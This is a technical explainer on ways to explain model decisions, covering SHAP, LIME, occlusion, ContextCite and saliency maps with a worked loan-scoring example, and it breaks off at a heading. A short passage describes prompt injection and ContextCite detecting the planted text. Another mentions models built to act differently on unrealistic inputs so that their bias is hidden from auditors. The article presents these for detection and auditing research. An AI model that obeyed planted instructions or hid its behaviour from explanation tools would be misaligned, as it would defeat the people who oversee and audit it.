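# Four ways to explain a model's decision: input attribution, training examples, concepts and distillation

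## What it means to explain one decision

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning concerned with telling people why a model produced a particular output. It is needed because of how these models are made. A bank that scores loan applications, for example, may use a model whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, which a computer set by working through past cases. The bank's staff can see the application and the refusal but still not know how the model got from one to the other.

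Courts and legislators now expect such an account. In a case from Austria, a mobile telephone operator turned away a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that the explanation must allow the customer to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers further rights whenever a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing, according to a European Parliament summary. Member states must apply the new rules from 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

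An explanation in this sense differs from a justification. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) distinguish describing the process that led to a decision from arguing that the decision was correct. A lender can justify refusing a loan by showing that people with high debts often default, even if debt played no part in the model's calculation. Even with justification set aside, "why did the model decide this?" combines several questions.

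### The parts of a model

A *model* is a procedure that turns an input, such as the columns of a loan application, into an output, such as a risk score. The decision then depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the procedure. *Training* means adjusting them on examples with known outcomes to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. To find out which way to move each parameter, the training program computes a *gradient*, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes for a tiny change in that parameter. Gradients can be computed for other quantities too. For example, the gradient of the risk score with respect to the input columns shows which column the score is most sensitive to.

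Many current models are neural networks, which compute in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its *activation*. Activations differ from one applicant to the next, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Four questions and the access they need

A refused applicant may want to know which parts of her application mattered. An *input attribution* scores each part of one input (such as a pixel, a word or a table column) by how much it contributed to the output. SHAP is a widely used method for computing these scores.

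She may instead ask which training examples shaped the decision. The *influence* of a training example is how much the model's output on her application would change if that example were left out of training or given more weight. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. *Similarity matching* shows her training examples that resemble her application, but does not establish that they caused the decision.

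A doctor looking at a classified X-ray would rather know whether the model detected fluid in the lung than see a list of pixels. Researchers try to answer such questions about concepts by looking for *concept vectors*, directions in activation space that they take to represent an idea such as "striped". Finally, someone may ask what simpler rule would reproduce the model's behaviour. *Distillation* trains a second, readable model on the original's outputs, and the explanation then uses it as a *surrogate* for the original.

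| Question | Family | Form of the answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this input mattered? | Input attribution | A score for each pixel, word or column | Outputs only, or gradients, depending on the method |
| Which training examples shaped the answer? | Training examples | A ranked list of past cases | Training data, plus gradients or the means to retrain |
| Which concepts did the model use? | Concepts | Named ideas, with a measure of their effect | Activations, often gradients, and examples of the concept |
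| What simpler rule reproduces the behaviour? | Distillation | A short rule list, tree or formula | Outputs on many inputs |

The access an auditor has, covered in the last column, often determines which method to use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect parameters, activations and gradients. Access to training data, documentation and source code is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who has every parameter of a credit model but not its training data still cannot name the past borrowers who shaped it. An intermediate arrangement between black-box and white-box access lets the auditor run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the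 parameters.

With black-box access, an auditor can attribute a decision to parts of the input only by altering inputs and watching the outputs change. Casper and colleagues consider such explanations often misleading, and cite work in which a developer manipulates them to hide a harmful decision rule. They argue for giving auditors more access. More access widens the choice of methods but does not make any one method correct.

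People also ask questions beyond these four. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language models, lists ten kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals (what would the model treat as a valid opposite example?) and explanations that a model writes in ordinary sentences.

Each kind of answer also leaves something out, and readers tend to fill the gap themselves. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture of a cat "carnivore", explained by a training image of a tiger. One reader concludes that the model has grouped the cat family together, while another concludes that it treats striped fur as a sign of meat-eating, and the tiger is compatible with both. A concept explanation identifies a concept without showing which part of the image activated it. If the concept is whiskers, a reader will assume that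 the cat's whiskers were responsible, when blades of grass in the background may have caused the same activations.

### Shared techniques

The communities that study these questions developed separately and use different vocabularies, but their methods have much in common. The position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that score input features, training examples and internal components of a model, such as single neurons. Perturbation, gradients and linear approximation recur in all three groups.

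Perturbation means changing something and observing what happens to the output. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square. Leave-one-out analysis retrains the model without one training example. Causal tracing corrupts a network's activations and then restores them one at a time to find which ones bring back the original output.

Gradients can be calculated instead of running the experiment. For an image, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel gives that pixel a score. For training examples, one method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at a training example and at the input under study, then multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the products. A large positive sum means that a training step on the training example would also have lowered the loss on the input under study. For internal components, attribution patching multiplies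 a gradient by the difference between a normal and a corrupted activation.

Linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the results of many perturbations and uses the weights as scores. LIME predicts the output based on which parts of the input are present, Datamodels based on which examples were in the training set, and COAR based on which components are intact.

Methods that share a technique tend to share its computing demands and faults. Perturbing an input with *d* parts, one part at a time, takes at least *d* runs of the model, while a gradient takes one or a few passes. Each removal of training examples requires another round of training, so an exact calculation over all subsets of *n* examples takes 2ⁿ rounds, which is more than a million for twenty examples. Removing things one at a time also misses effects that depend on two of them together, whether they are training examples,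 words or columns. Methods that rely on random sampling can give different scores when rerun with a different random seed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some methods do not fit their scheme, including nonlinear surrogates and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). Their third category also overlaps only partly with explanation by concepts, because a neuron's score measures how much the neuron mattered, not what, if anything, it represents. The methods are similar in technique, since the same software can compute gradients with respect to pixels or parameters, but the two kinds of gradient are used to answer different questions.

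### One decision, the whole model, and models built to be readable

A *local* explanation covers one decision, and a *global* explanation covers the model as a whole. The two can differ and both be correct, since income may matter most across all applicants while debt matters most for this one. Madsen and colleagues add a middle level for explanations of an output class, where they place concept explanations. Knowing that stripes matter for the class "zebra" does not by itself explain why the model called a particular photograph a zebra. Distillation can be global or local, depending on whether the surrogate has to match the model everywhere or only on inputs close to the one under study.

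All the methods so far are *post hoc*, meaning that people apply them to a model after training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should do this. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it could replace the model, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group she is in. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the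 number of past crimes predicts equally well.

Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data used in most credit scoring. She grants that readability is much harder to define for images. Madsen and colleagues answer that readable designs usually have to be worked out task by task, that industry rarely does so, and that after a harmful mistake someone has to explain the model that was actually running. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

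### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it is true to what the model computes, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two, because either can occur without the other. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than no explanation, because the judge relies on something false and has no reason to doubt it.

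Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they perform better, although every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its decision. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third, separate quality. Part of the thesis examines whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable, which remains unsettled. Jacovi and Goldberg expect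 no method to be faithful everywhere, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### The loan example

One way round the difficulty is to explain a model whose workings are already in plain view. Suppose that a lender computes a risk score *r* from two columns. *L* is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 if she has high debt and 0 otherwise:

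*r* = 10*L* + 20*D* + 30*LD*

The lender refuses anyone whose score exceeds 55. Half the people in the data have a low income and half have high debt, independently of each other. The records contain a third column, *P*, which is 1 if the person lives in a postal area the lender has flagged. The formula does not use *P*, but *P* equals *L* for everyone in the data.

| *L* | *D* | *P* | Share of people | *r* | Decision |
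|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | one quarter | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | one quarter | 10 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | one quarter | 20 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | one quarter | 60 | refuse |

The applicant has *L* = *D* = *P* = 1, so her score is 60 and the lender refuses her. We can use this example to test explanation methods because we know the true reason, which is that she has both a low income and high debt. She would have scored 20 with a higher income or 10 with lower debt, and either score would have been low enough for approval. A different address would have changed nothing. Of her 60 points, 10 come from income alone, 20 from debt alone, and 30 from the combination. Any method that gives each column a single score has to assign those 30 points to individual columns, although they belong to neither income nor debt alone.

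Column *P* can mislead in a different way. The rule "refuse people with high debt in flagged areas" reproduces every decision in the table, so its *fidelity*, the match between its outputs and the model's on a stated set of inputs, is perfect on this data. The rule is still unfaithful, but this shows only on inputs that the data do not contain. For a person with high debt and a good income in a flagged area, for example, the formula gives 20 and approves, while the rule refuses.

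Rudin describes the same error in predicting reoffending. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate can match the predictions closely and produce the explanation that someone is predicted to be arrested because they are black. She would call this a summary of predictions. In the loan data, everyone the lender refuses lives in a flagged area, and a regulator may well want to know that. But an applicant given this as the reason for her refusal would contest her address, when the decision was based on her income and debt.

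The formula has no layers and was not trained, so it can be used as it stands to test input attributions and surrogates. Answering questions about training examples or activations requires a version fitted to such records.

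## Attribution by removing inputs: occlusion, SHAP and LIME

The loan formula returns a score for any combination of columns, so an analyst can alter one column of the refused application, run the formula again and see how much the score changes. Occlusion, SHAP and LIME are all based on this experiment, which requires only black-box access.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses the output to explain. For the loan, this could be the score *r* or the decision itself. The choice matters because a change can move the score from 60 to 56 without changing the refusal. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of one class.

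The user next chooses the units, the parts of the input that will each receive a score. An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so people usually group them into patches. In a table, software often stores a category such as occupation as several yes/no columns. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used census data in which occupation alone would have received 15 separate scores, and merged them into one.

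Representing an input differently can change its SHAP score, even when the change looks harmless. Patel trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with one of three values before giving it to the model. The predicted class changed for 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 94% of those tested, the class stayed the same but SHAP's score for age changed more than it normally does between two runs on unchanged data. The three highest-scoring columns usually stayed the same, so the ranking was much more stable than the sizes of the scores.

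Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the analyst must also choose a replacement for any part removed. The replacement comes from the *reference input*, the input or set of inputs that the analyst compares with the one under study. The replacement might be a grey patch, a zero or a value copied from another person's record.

The last step is to run the model on the altered inputs and combine the results. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, express the whole family in one formula:

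score of part *i* = Σ *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of parts, not including *i*, that keep their original values, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when all other parts take their values from the reference input. If there are several reference inputs, *v*(*S*) is the average output over them. Each bracket is the change in output from restoring part *i* when the parts in *S* already have their original values, and *w*(*S*) is the weight given to that change. The methods differ in their weights and in how they define *v*.

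### Occlusion

Occlusion measures each part's effect only once, with every other part present. With zero as the replacement value, removing low income from the refused application lowers the score from 60 to 20, a drop of 40. Removing only high debt lowers it to 10, a drop of 50, and removing only the postal area changes nothing. The drops add up to 90, although the score is only 60, because the 30 points for the combination of low income and high debt disappear in both tests and so are counted twice.

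Each drop measures only how much lower the score would be if that one column were different. An applicant who wants to know whether a better income would have got her the loan can use the income figure directly, but it is a mistake to read the drops as shares of the score.

When parts duplicate each other, removing them one at a time instead understates their importance. Suppose the lender refused everyone with a low income *or* high debt. Removing either one from this application would not change the refusal, so both columns would score zero. Removing several parts at once can reveal such cases. RISE, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an advance on occlusion, covers several regions of an image at a time and combines the results.

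### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. It accounts for their combined effects by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join. In the loan example, the analyst starts from the reference input, restores the applicant's columns one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. If income comes first, it adds 10 points and debt then adds 50. If debt comes first, it adds 20 and income then adds 40. The averages are 25 for income and 35 for debt, which sum to the total change of 60. The postal area gets 0 because it adds nothing in any order.

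For *n* columns, the general formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of columns that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of columns in it. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula and justified it by three properties:

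- *Local accuracy*: the scores and the output for the reference input add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a part that is absent from the original input scores zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. But the theorem takes *v* as given, so it determines how to divide the changes in output, not what the analyst should put in place of a missing column.

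A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of changing an input. The applicant's income has a Shapley value of 25, but a higher income would lower her risk score by 40. If the lender reports only the 25, she may underestimate how much a pay rise would have helped her.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of columns, which means 4,096 subsets for twelve columns. KernelSHAP avoids most of them by turning the problem into a regression. It draws a sample of subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which columns are present. A subset that keeps *k* of the *n* columns gets the weight

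(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* columns from *n*. With twelve columns, a subset that keeps one column weighs 252 times as much as one that keeps six. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, which means that the fitted sum has to match the model exactly on both.

The loan example can be worked by hand if we leave out the postal area. The fit must give 0 for the empty set and 60 for the full set, so the two scores must add up to 60. Income alone gives 10 and debt alone gives 20, and the fit weights these two cases equally. The scores that add up to 60 and minimize the squared error, (10 − *φ*_L)² + (20 − *φ*_D)², are 25 for income and 35 for debt. These are the Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit produces them in the general case.

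With many columns, KernelSHAP's result is an estimate that varies with the sample. By default, the SHAP library also selects a few columns and can set the attributions of the others to exactly zero, even when the model uses them. Patel turned this default off.

Many credit models are collections of decision trees. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as an extension of SHAP to tree-based models. TreeSHAP is faster because it follows the branches of each tree instead of querying the model from outside, so it doesn't have to run through every subset of columns. One version fills in missing columns from a reference set, while another uses the number of training records that went down each branch. The two can give different scores for the same decision, so a report should name the version used.

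### The choice of reference input

The figures of 25 and 35 compare the applicant with someone who has a good income and little debt. Suppose she asks instead why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, who also has a low income but has no debt. The reference input is now *L* = 1, *D* = 0, *P* = 1, with a score of 10. Restoring her income doesn't change the score, because her neighbour's income is also low, and restoring her debt adds 50 regardless of the order in which the inputs are restored. The Shapley values for *L*, *D* and *P* are therefore 0, 50 and 0.

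The model and the applicant are the same in both explanations, but income gets 25 points in one and none in the other. Both scores are correct because each explanation compares the applicant with a different reference input. A reader who sees the scores without the reference input cannot tell which comparison they describe.

A lender is more likely to use its whole population as the reference. The average score is 22.5, which leaves 37.5 points to divide among the inputs. If the analyst fixes the applicant's low income and fills in debt from everyone's records, the average score rises to 35. Fixing high debt and filling in income gives 40. Income adds 12.5 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes after debt, an average of 16.25. Debt adds 17.5 when it comes first and 25 when it comes after income, an average of 21.25. The postal area again gets nothing.

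### The dispute over correlated columns

That calculation used the *interventional* version of SHAP, which fills in each missing column without regard to the columns already fixed. It combined the applicant's low income with postal areas from people who have good incomes, though nobody in the data has a low income and lives outside a flagged area. The *conditional* version averages only over people who share the values fixed so far. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, but to compute them they assume that the columns are independent, which produces the interventional version. KernelSHAP still uses the interventional version by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

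The conditional version gives different attributions for the loan data. Knowing that someone lives in a flagged area is as informative as knowing that she has a low income, so either fact alone raises the expected score from 22.5 to 35. Whichever of the two is added first raises the score, and the other then adds nothing. Across the six possible orders, income adds 12.5 twice, 20 once and nothing three times, an average of 7.5. The postal area also gets 7.5, even though the formula never uses it.

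| Method | Reference input | *L* | *D* | *P* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | All zeros | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Shapley | All zeros | 25 | 35 | 0 | 60 |
| Shapley | Low income, no debt | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shapley, interventional | Population | 16.25 | 21.25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Shapley, conditional | Population | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |

*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) defends the interventional version on causal grounds. It argues that an explanation of the model should describe what happens when somebody changes one of its inputs, so the correlations between people's incomes and addresses are irrelevant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also objects to crediting a column that the model ignores, and argues for comparison with a single explicit reference input. *Problems with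 Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes both versions, because the interventional one depends on unrealistic inputs and the other can credit unused columns. Patel cites Chen and colleagues, who hold that the two versions answer different questions and that neither is right for every purpose.

If the lender replaces income with postal area throughout the loan formula, so that *r* = 10*P* + 20*D* + 30*PD*, everyone in the data keeps the same score. The interventional version moves the 16.25 points from income to postal area, as it should. The conditional version still gives 7.5, 22.5 and 7.5, so its attributions don't show whether the lender uses income or postal area.

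Suppose the lender keeps the original formula but adds 40 points for low-income people outside flagged areas. No such people exist in the data, so again nobody's score changes, and the conditional values stay the same. The interventional values become 26.25 for income, 21.25 for debt and −10 for postal area, because the calculation includes these imaginary people.

The interventional version is better for an applicant who wants to know how the model used her data, provided someone has checked how the model treats unusual combinations of inputs. A regulator who wants to know how closely the lender's scores follow postal areas can learn more from the conditional version.

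Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, object to both because both use average outputs. Their example is a model with two yes/no inputs. It returns 1 if the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, it returns −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the output can change only if the first input changes. Yet with all four combinations equally likely, the first input's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Fixing the first input at 1 raises the average output by 0.25 if it is fixed before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed after, so its contributions cancel.

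The ranking in this example is backwards for the many readers who want to know what would have to change to get a different output. A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores describe only how the output departs from an average.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace *v*. In their main proposal, *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the columns in *S* guarantees the same decision whatever the other columns contain, and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, a set of columns guarantees a refusal only if it includes both income and debt, so these score one half each and the postal area scores zero. These scores fit the true reason well, but they no longer show that debt adds more points than income.

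The new scores are hard to compute, even for some kinds of model on which ordinary SHAP values are quick. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tested a change that needs less computation, which runs the existing SHAP software on a function that records only whether the output stays the same. On six small decision trees, the standard software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. The modified version is not guaranteed to avoid such errors, though, and they did not attempt a larger test because exact scores are feasible only for very simple models.

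### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) a year before SHAP. LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum that has few enough terms for a person to read. The steps are as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as words or image patches.
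2. Create altered copies by choosing at random how many parts to keep and which ones.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* is a width that the analyst sets.
5. Select at most *K* parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

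The coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a *shortcut*, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, and this could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

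The width *σ* has a large effect on the scores. In the loan example, suppose the analyst evaluates every combination of present and absent columns once, with absent columns set to zero. If all combinations have equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 25 for income and 35 for debt. If the weight halves with each column removed, they are 30 and 40. As the weight falls off more steeply, they approach the occlusion scores, 40 and 50. The fitted sum also need not equal the model's output. With the halving weights, it is 56.7 for the applicant, while the model gives 60. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its weights are a rule of thumb and its scores can lack local accuracy or consistency.

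Random sampling can also make the scores change from run to run. If a run draws only the full application, income alone and neither column, the fit gives income 10 points and debt 50. If another run draws debt alone instead of income alone, income gets 40 and debt 20. A real run uses thousands of samples, but an image with 50 patches has about a million billion combinations, so the sample covers few of them.

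Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise because the weights favour copies close to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to ignore and names sampling as one source. Patel measured the sampling noise on the census model by running each method repeatedly on the same people. LIME's score for age, as a share of all the scores in an explanation, moved about five times as far between runs as KernelSHAP's. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The comparison was unequal because LIME used 5,000 altered records per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets, each filled in from 40 other records.

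Anyone producing a LIME explanation can repeat it with several random seeds and report the spread. Using more samples reduces the spread, but it doesn't show which *σ* to choose or make a straight line fit a curved function. Patel's LIME fits typically explained about 55% of the variation in the model's output around a person, and one fit in five explained less than half. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of the fit. They also point out that image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not in any one patch.

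### Inputs the model never saw

Removal often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it. If the software stores occupation as yes/no columns, LIME's standard treatment of tables can create a person with two occupations or none. Patel avoided a similar problem in KernelSHAP by using real records as the reference set. An averaged record would have contained a fractional occupation code, which the model treats as no occupation.

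A model's outputs on such inputs may be erratic, because training never corrected them. If covering a bird's head lowers the probability of "bird", the head may have mattered, or the grey square covering it may have caused the drop. Developers can exploit this ambiguity to manipulate explanations. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who hid a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by making the model act differently on unrealistic inputs.

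The *deletion test*, the most common test of an input attribution, has the same weakness. The analyst removes the highest-scoring parts first and measures how quickly the output falls. The output may fall steeply because the attribution found the parts that mattered, or only because removing them made the input strange. The test also favours methods that resemble it. If the analyst removes only one part, no method can beat occlusion, because occlusion ranks parts by how much the output drops when each is removed.

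In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to remove the problem by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative value in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Several popular gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two variants that use the average squared gradient, or the variance of the gradients, across noisy copies of an image did much better.

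One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one whose decision needed explaining, and it can use information that the original ignored. If an analyst blanks out the income column in the loan data and retrains, the new model will use postal area instead and predict just as well. ROAR would then count income as unimportant, even though the original formula depends on it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, add that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class, so a network may recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. ROAR also requires many rounds of training. It evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so a good result doesn't establish that any particular explanation is right.

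### Scoring the passages in a prompt

Removal is easier with text, because a prompt with one sentence missing is usually still readable. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models that answer questions from supplied documents, to find which sentences led the model to make a given statement. Those sentences may not support the statement. If the model misread a source, ContextCite should identify the sentence it misread, while a search for supporting sentences would find nothing.

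ContextCite removes each sentence with probability one half and calculates the probability *p* that the model produces the original statement from the rest. It repeats this with different random selections, converts each *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and uses Lasso to fit a weighted sum whose weights are the sentences' scores. The method is similar to LIME, except that every altered prompt counts equally. In the tests, this worked better than KernelSHAP's weighting, especially with few altered prompts. The user needs the probability that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, which a service that returns only finished answers does not provide.

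In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough to score 98 sentences. So few runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of runs needed grows with the number of those sentences but only slowly with the length of the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 runs, it matched or beat every alternative, including scores from gradients and from attention weights. The tests deleted sentences, so they show that ContextCite predicts the effects of removing sentences, which is also what it is fitted to do.

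One application is detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer. According to the paper's main text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In the appendix, it did so for 90 of 91 successful attacks on one model, but for only 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones on another. At least one of the misses looks like a correct attribution. The model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, with or without the planted text, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire.

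Removing sentences can cause other failures. If several sentences contain the same fact, removing one has little effect, and the weighted sum fits poorly. The method may find no source for a statement such as "He is 34 years old" because the model derived it from its own previous sentence, "He was born in 1990". Deleting a sentence can also change whom "he" refers to in the next one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside some altered prompts and checking how well the scores predict the model's behaviour on them. This check requires only a few more runs and would reveal a poor fit, but it could not detect a change in whom a pronoun refers to.

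ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, and later work has focused on reducing this. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of passages one at a time. It can give up some accuracy for speed by using a smaller model in place of the large one, or by scoring groups of passages first and examining only the most promising groups in detail.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which explains a new answer from the attention weights the model has already computed, without removing any of the input. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging them gives poor attributions for some models. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by comparing that head's weights with the measured effects of removal on 2,000 training examples, with 32 altered prompts each. This training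 takes about as much computation as running ContextCite on 2,000 answers. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model, and the scores are about as accurate as those from ContextCite's approach with many altered prompts.

AT2 can also score the sentences of reasoning that some models write before they answer. In tests on a small reasoning model, its scores again came close to the removal-based ones. A high score means that removing the sentence would make the final answer less likely, but not that the sentence accurately describes how the model reached its answer. AT2 requires white-box access.

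## Attribution by gradients: saliency maps and integrated gradients

Scoring every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph by removing one pixel at a time takes more than 50,000 runs of the model. An analyst with white-box access can instead compute a gradient, which gives a score for every pixel from one forward and one backward pass through the network. People usually display the scores as a *saliency map*, a picture in which brighter pixels have higher scores.

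### The gradient and its variants

The plain gradient map gives each part of the input the score ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the class score *S* changes when that part changes by a tiny amount. In the loan example, if *L* and *D* can take any value from 0 to 1, the gradient is 10 + 30*D* for income and 20 + 30*L* for debt. The refused applicant's scores are therefore 40 for income, 50 for debt and 0 for postal area. They match the occlusion scores because the formula is a straight line in each column when the other column stays fixed. A neural network's output usually curves, so a gradient can differ greatly from the effect of removing that part of the input.

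*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. In a linear model, the result equals what each column adds to the output. The applicant's columns all equal 1, so her scores remain 40 and 50. They add up to 90 instead of 60, for the same reason as the occlusion scores.

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like noise because the gradient can change sharply between two almost identical images. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and averages their gradient maps.

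Guided Backprop changes the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient flows back only through the units that were active. Guided Backprop also sets negative gradients to zero at each unit, which removes evidence against the class. If the output is one unit's activation minus another's, the second unit's input has a gradient of −1 but a Guided Backprop score of 0. Its maps are sharp and attractive, but their values are no longer rates of change of the model's output. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backprop recovers the input image and does not reflect how the network decides.

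Grad-CAM applies to image networks with convolutional layers, which run the same small filters over every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score over each one, which gives one weight per filter. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results at each position, and replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if two filters have weights of 2 and −1, a position where their activations are 3 and 1 scores 5. A position where they are 1 and 4 totals −2, so it scores 0. The resulting map is much coarser than the image, so it marks regions rather than single pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to add detail.

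Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units in the layer below, then repeats the division down to the input. Under the basic rule, each unit's share is proportional to its contribution, which is its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contributed 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. Other versions treat positive and negative contributions differently.

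### Saturation and integrated gradients

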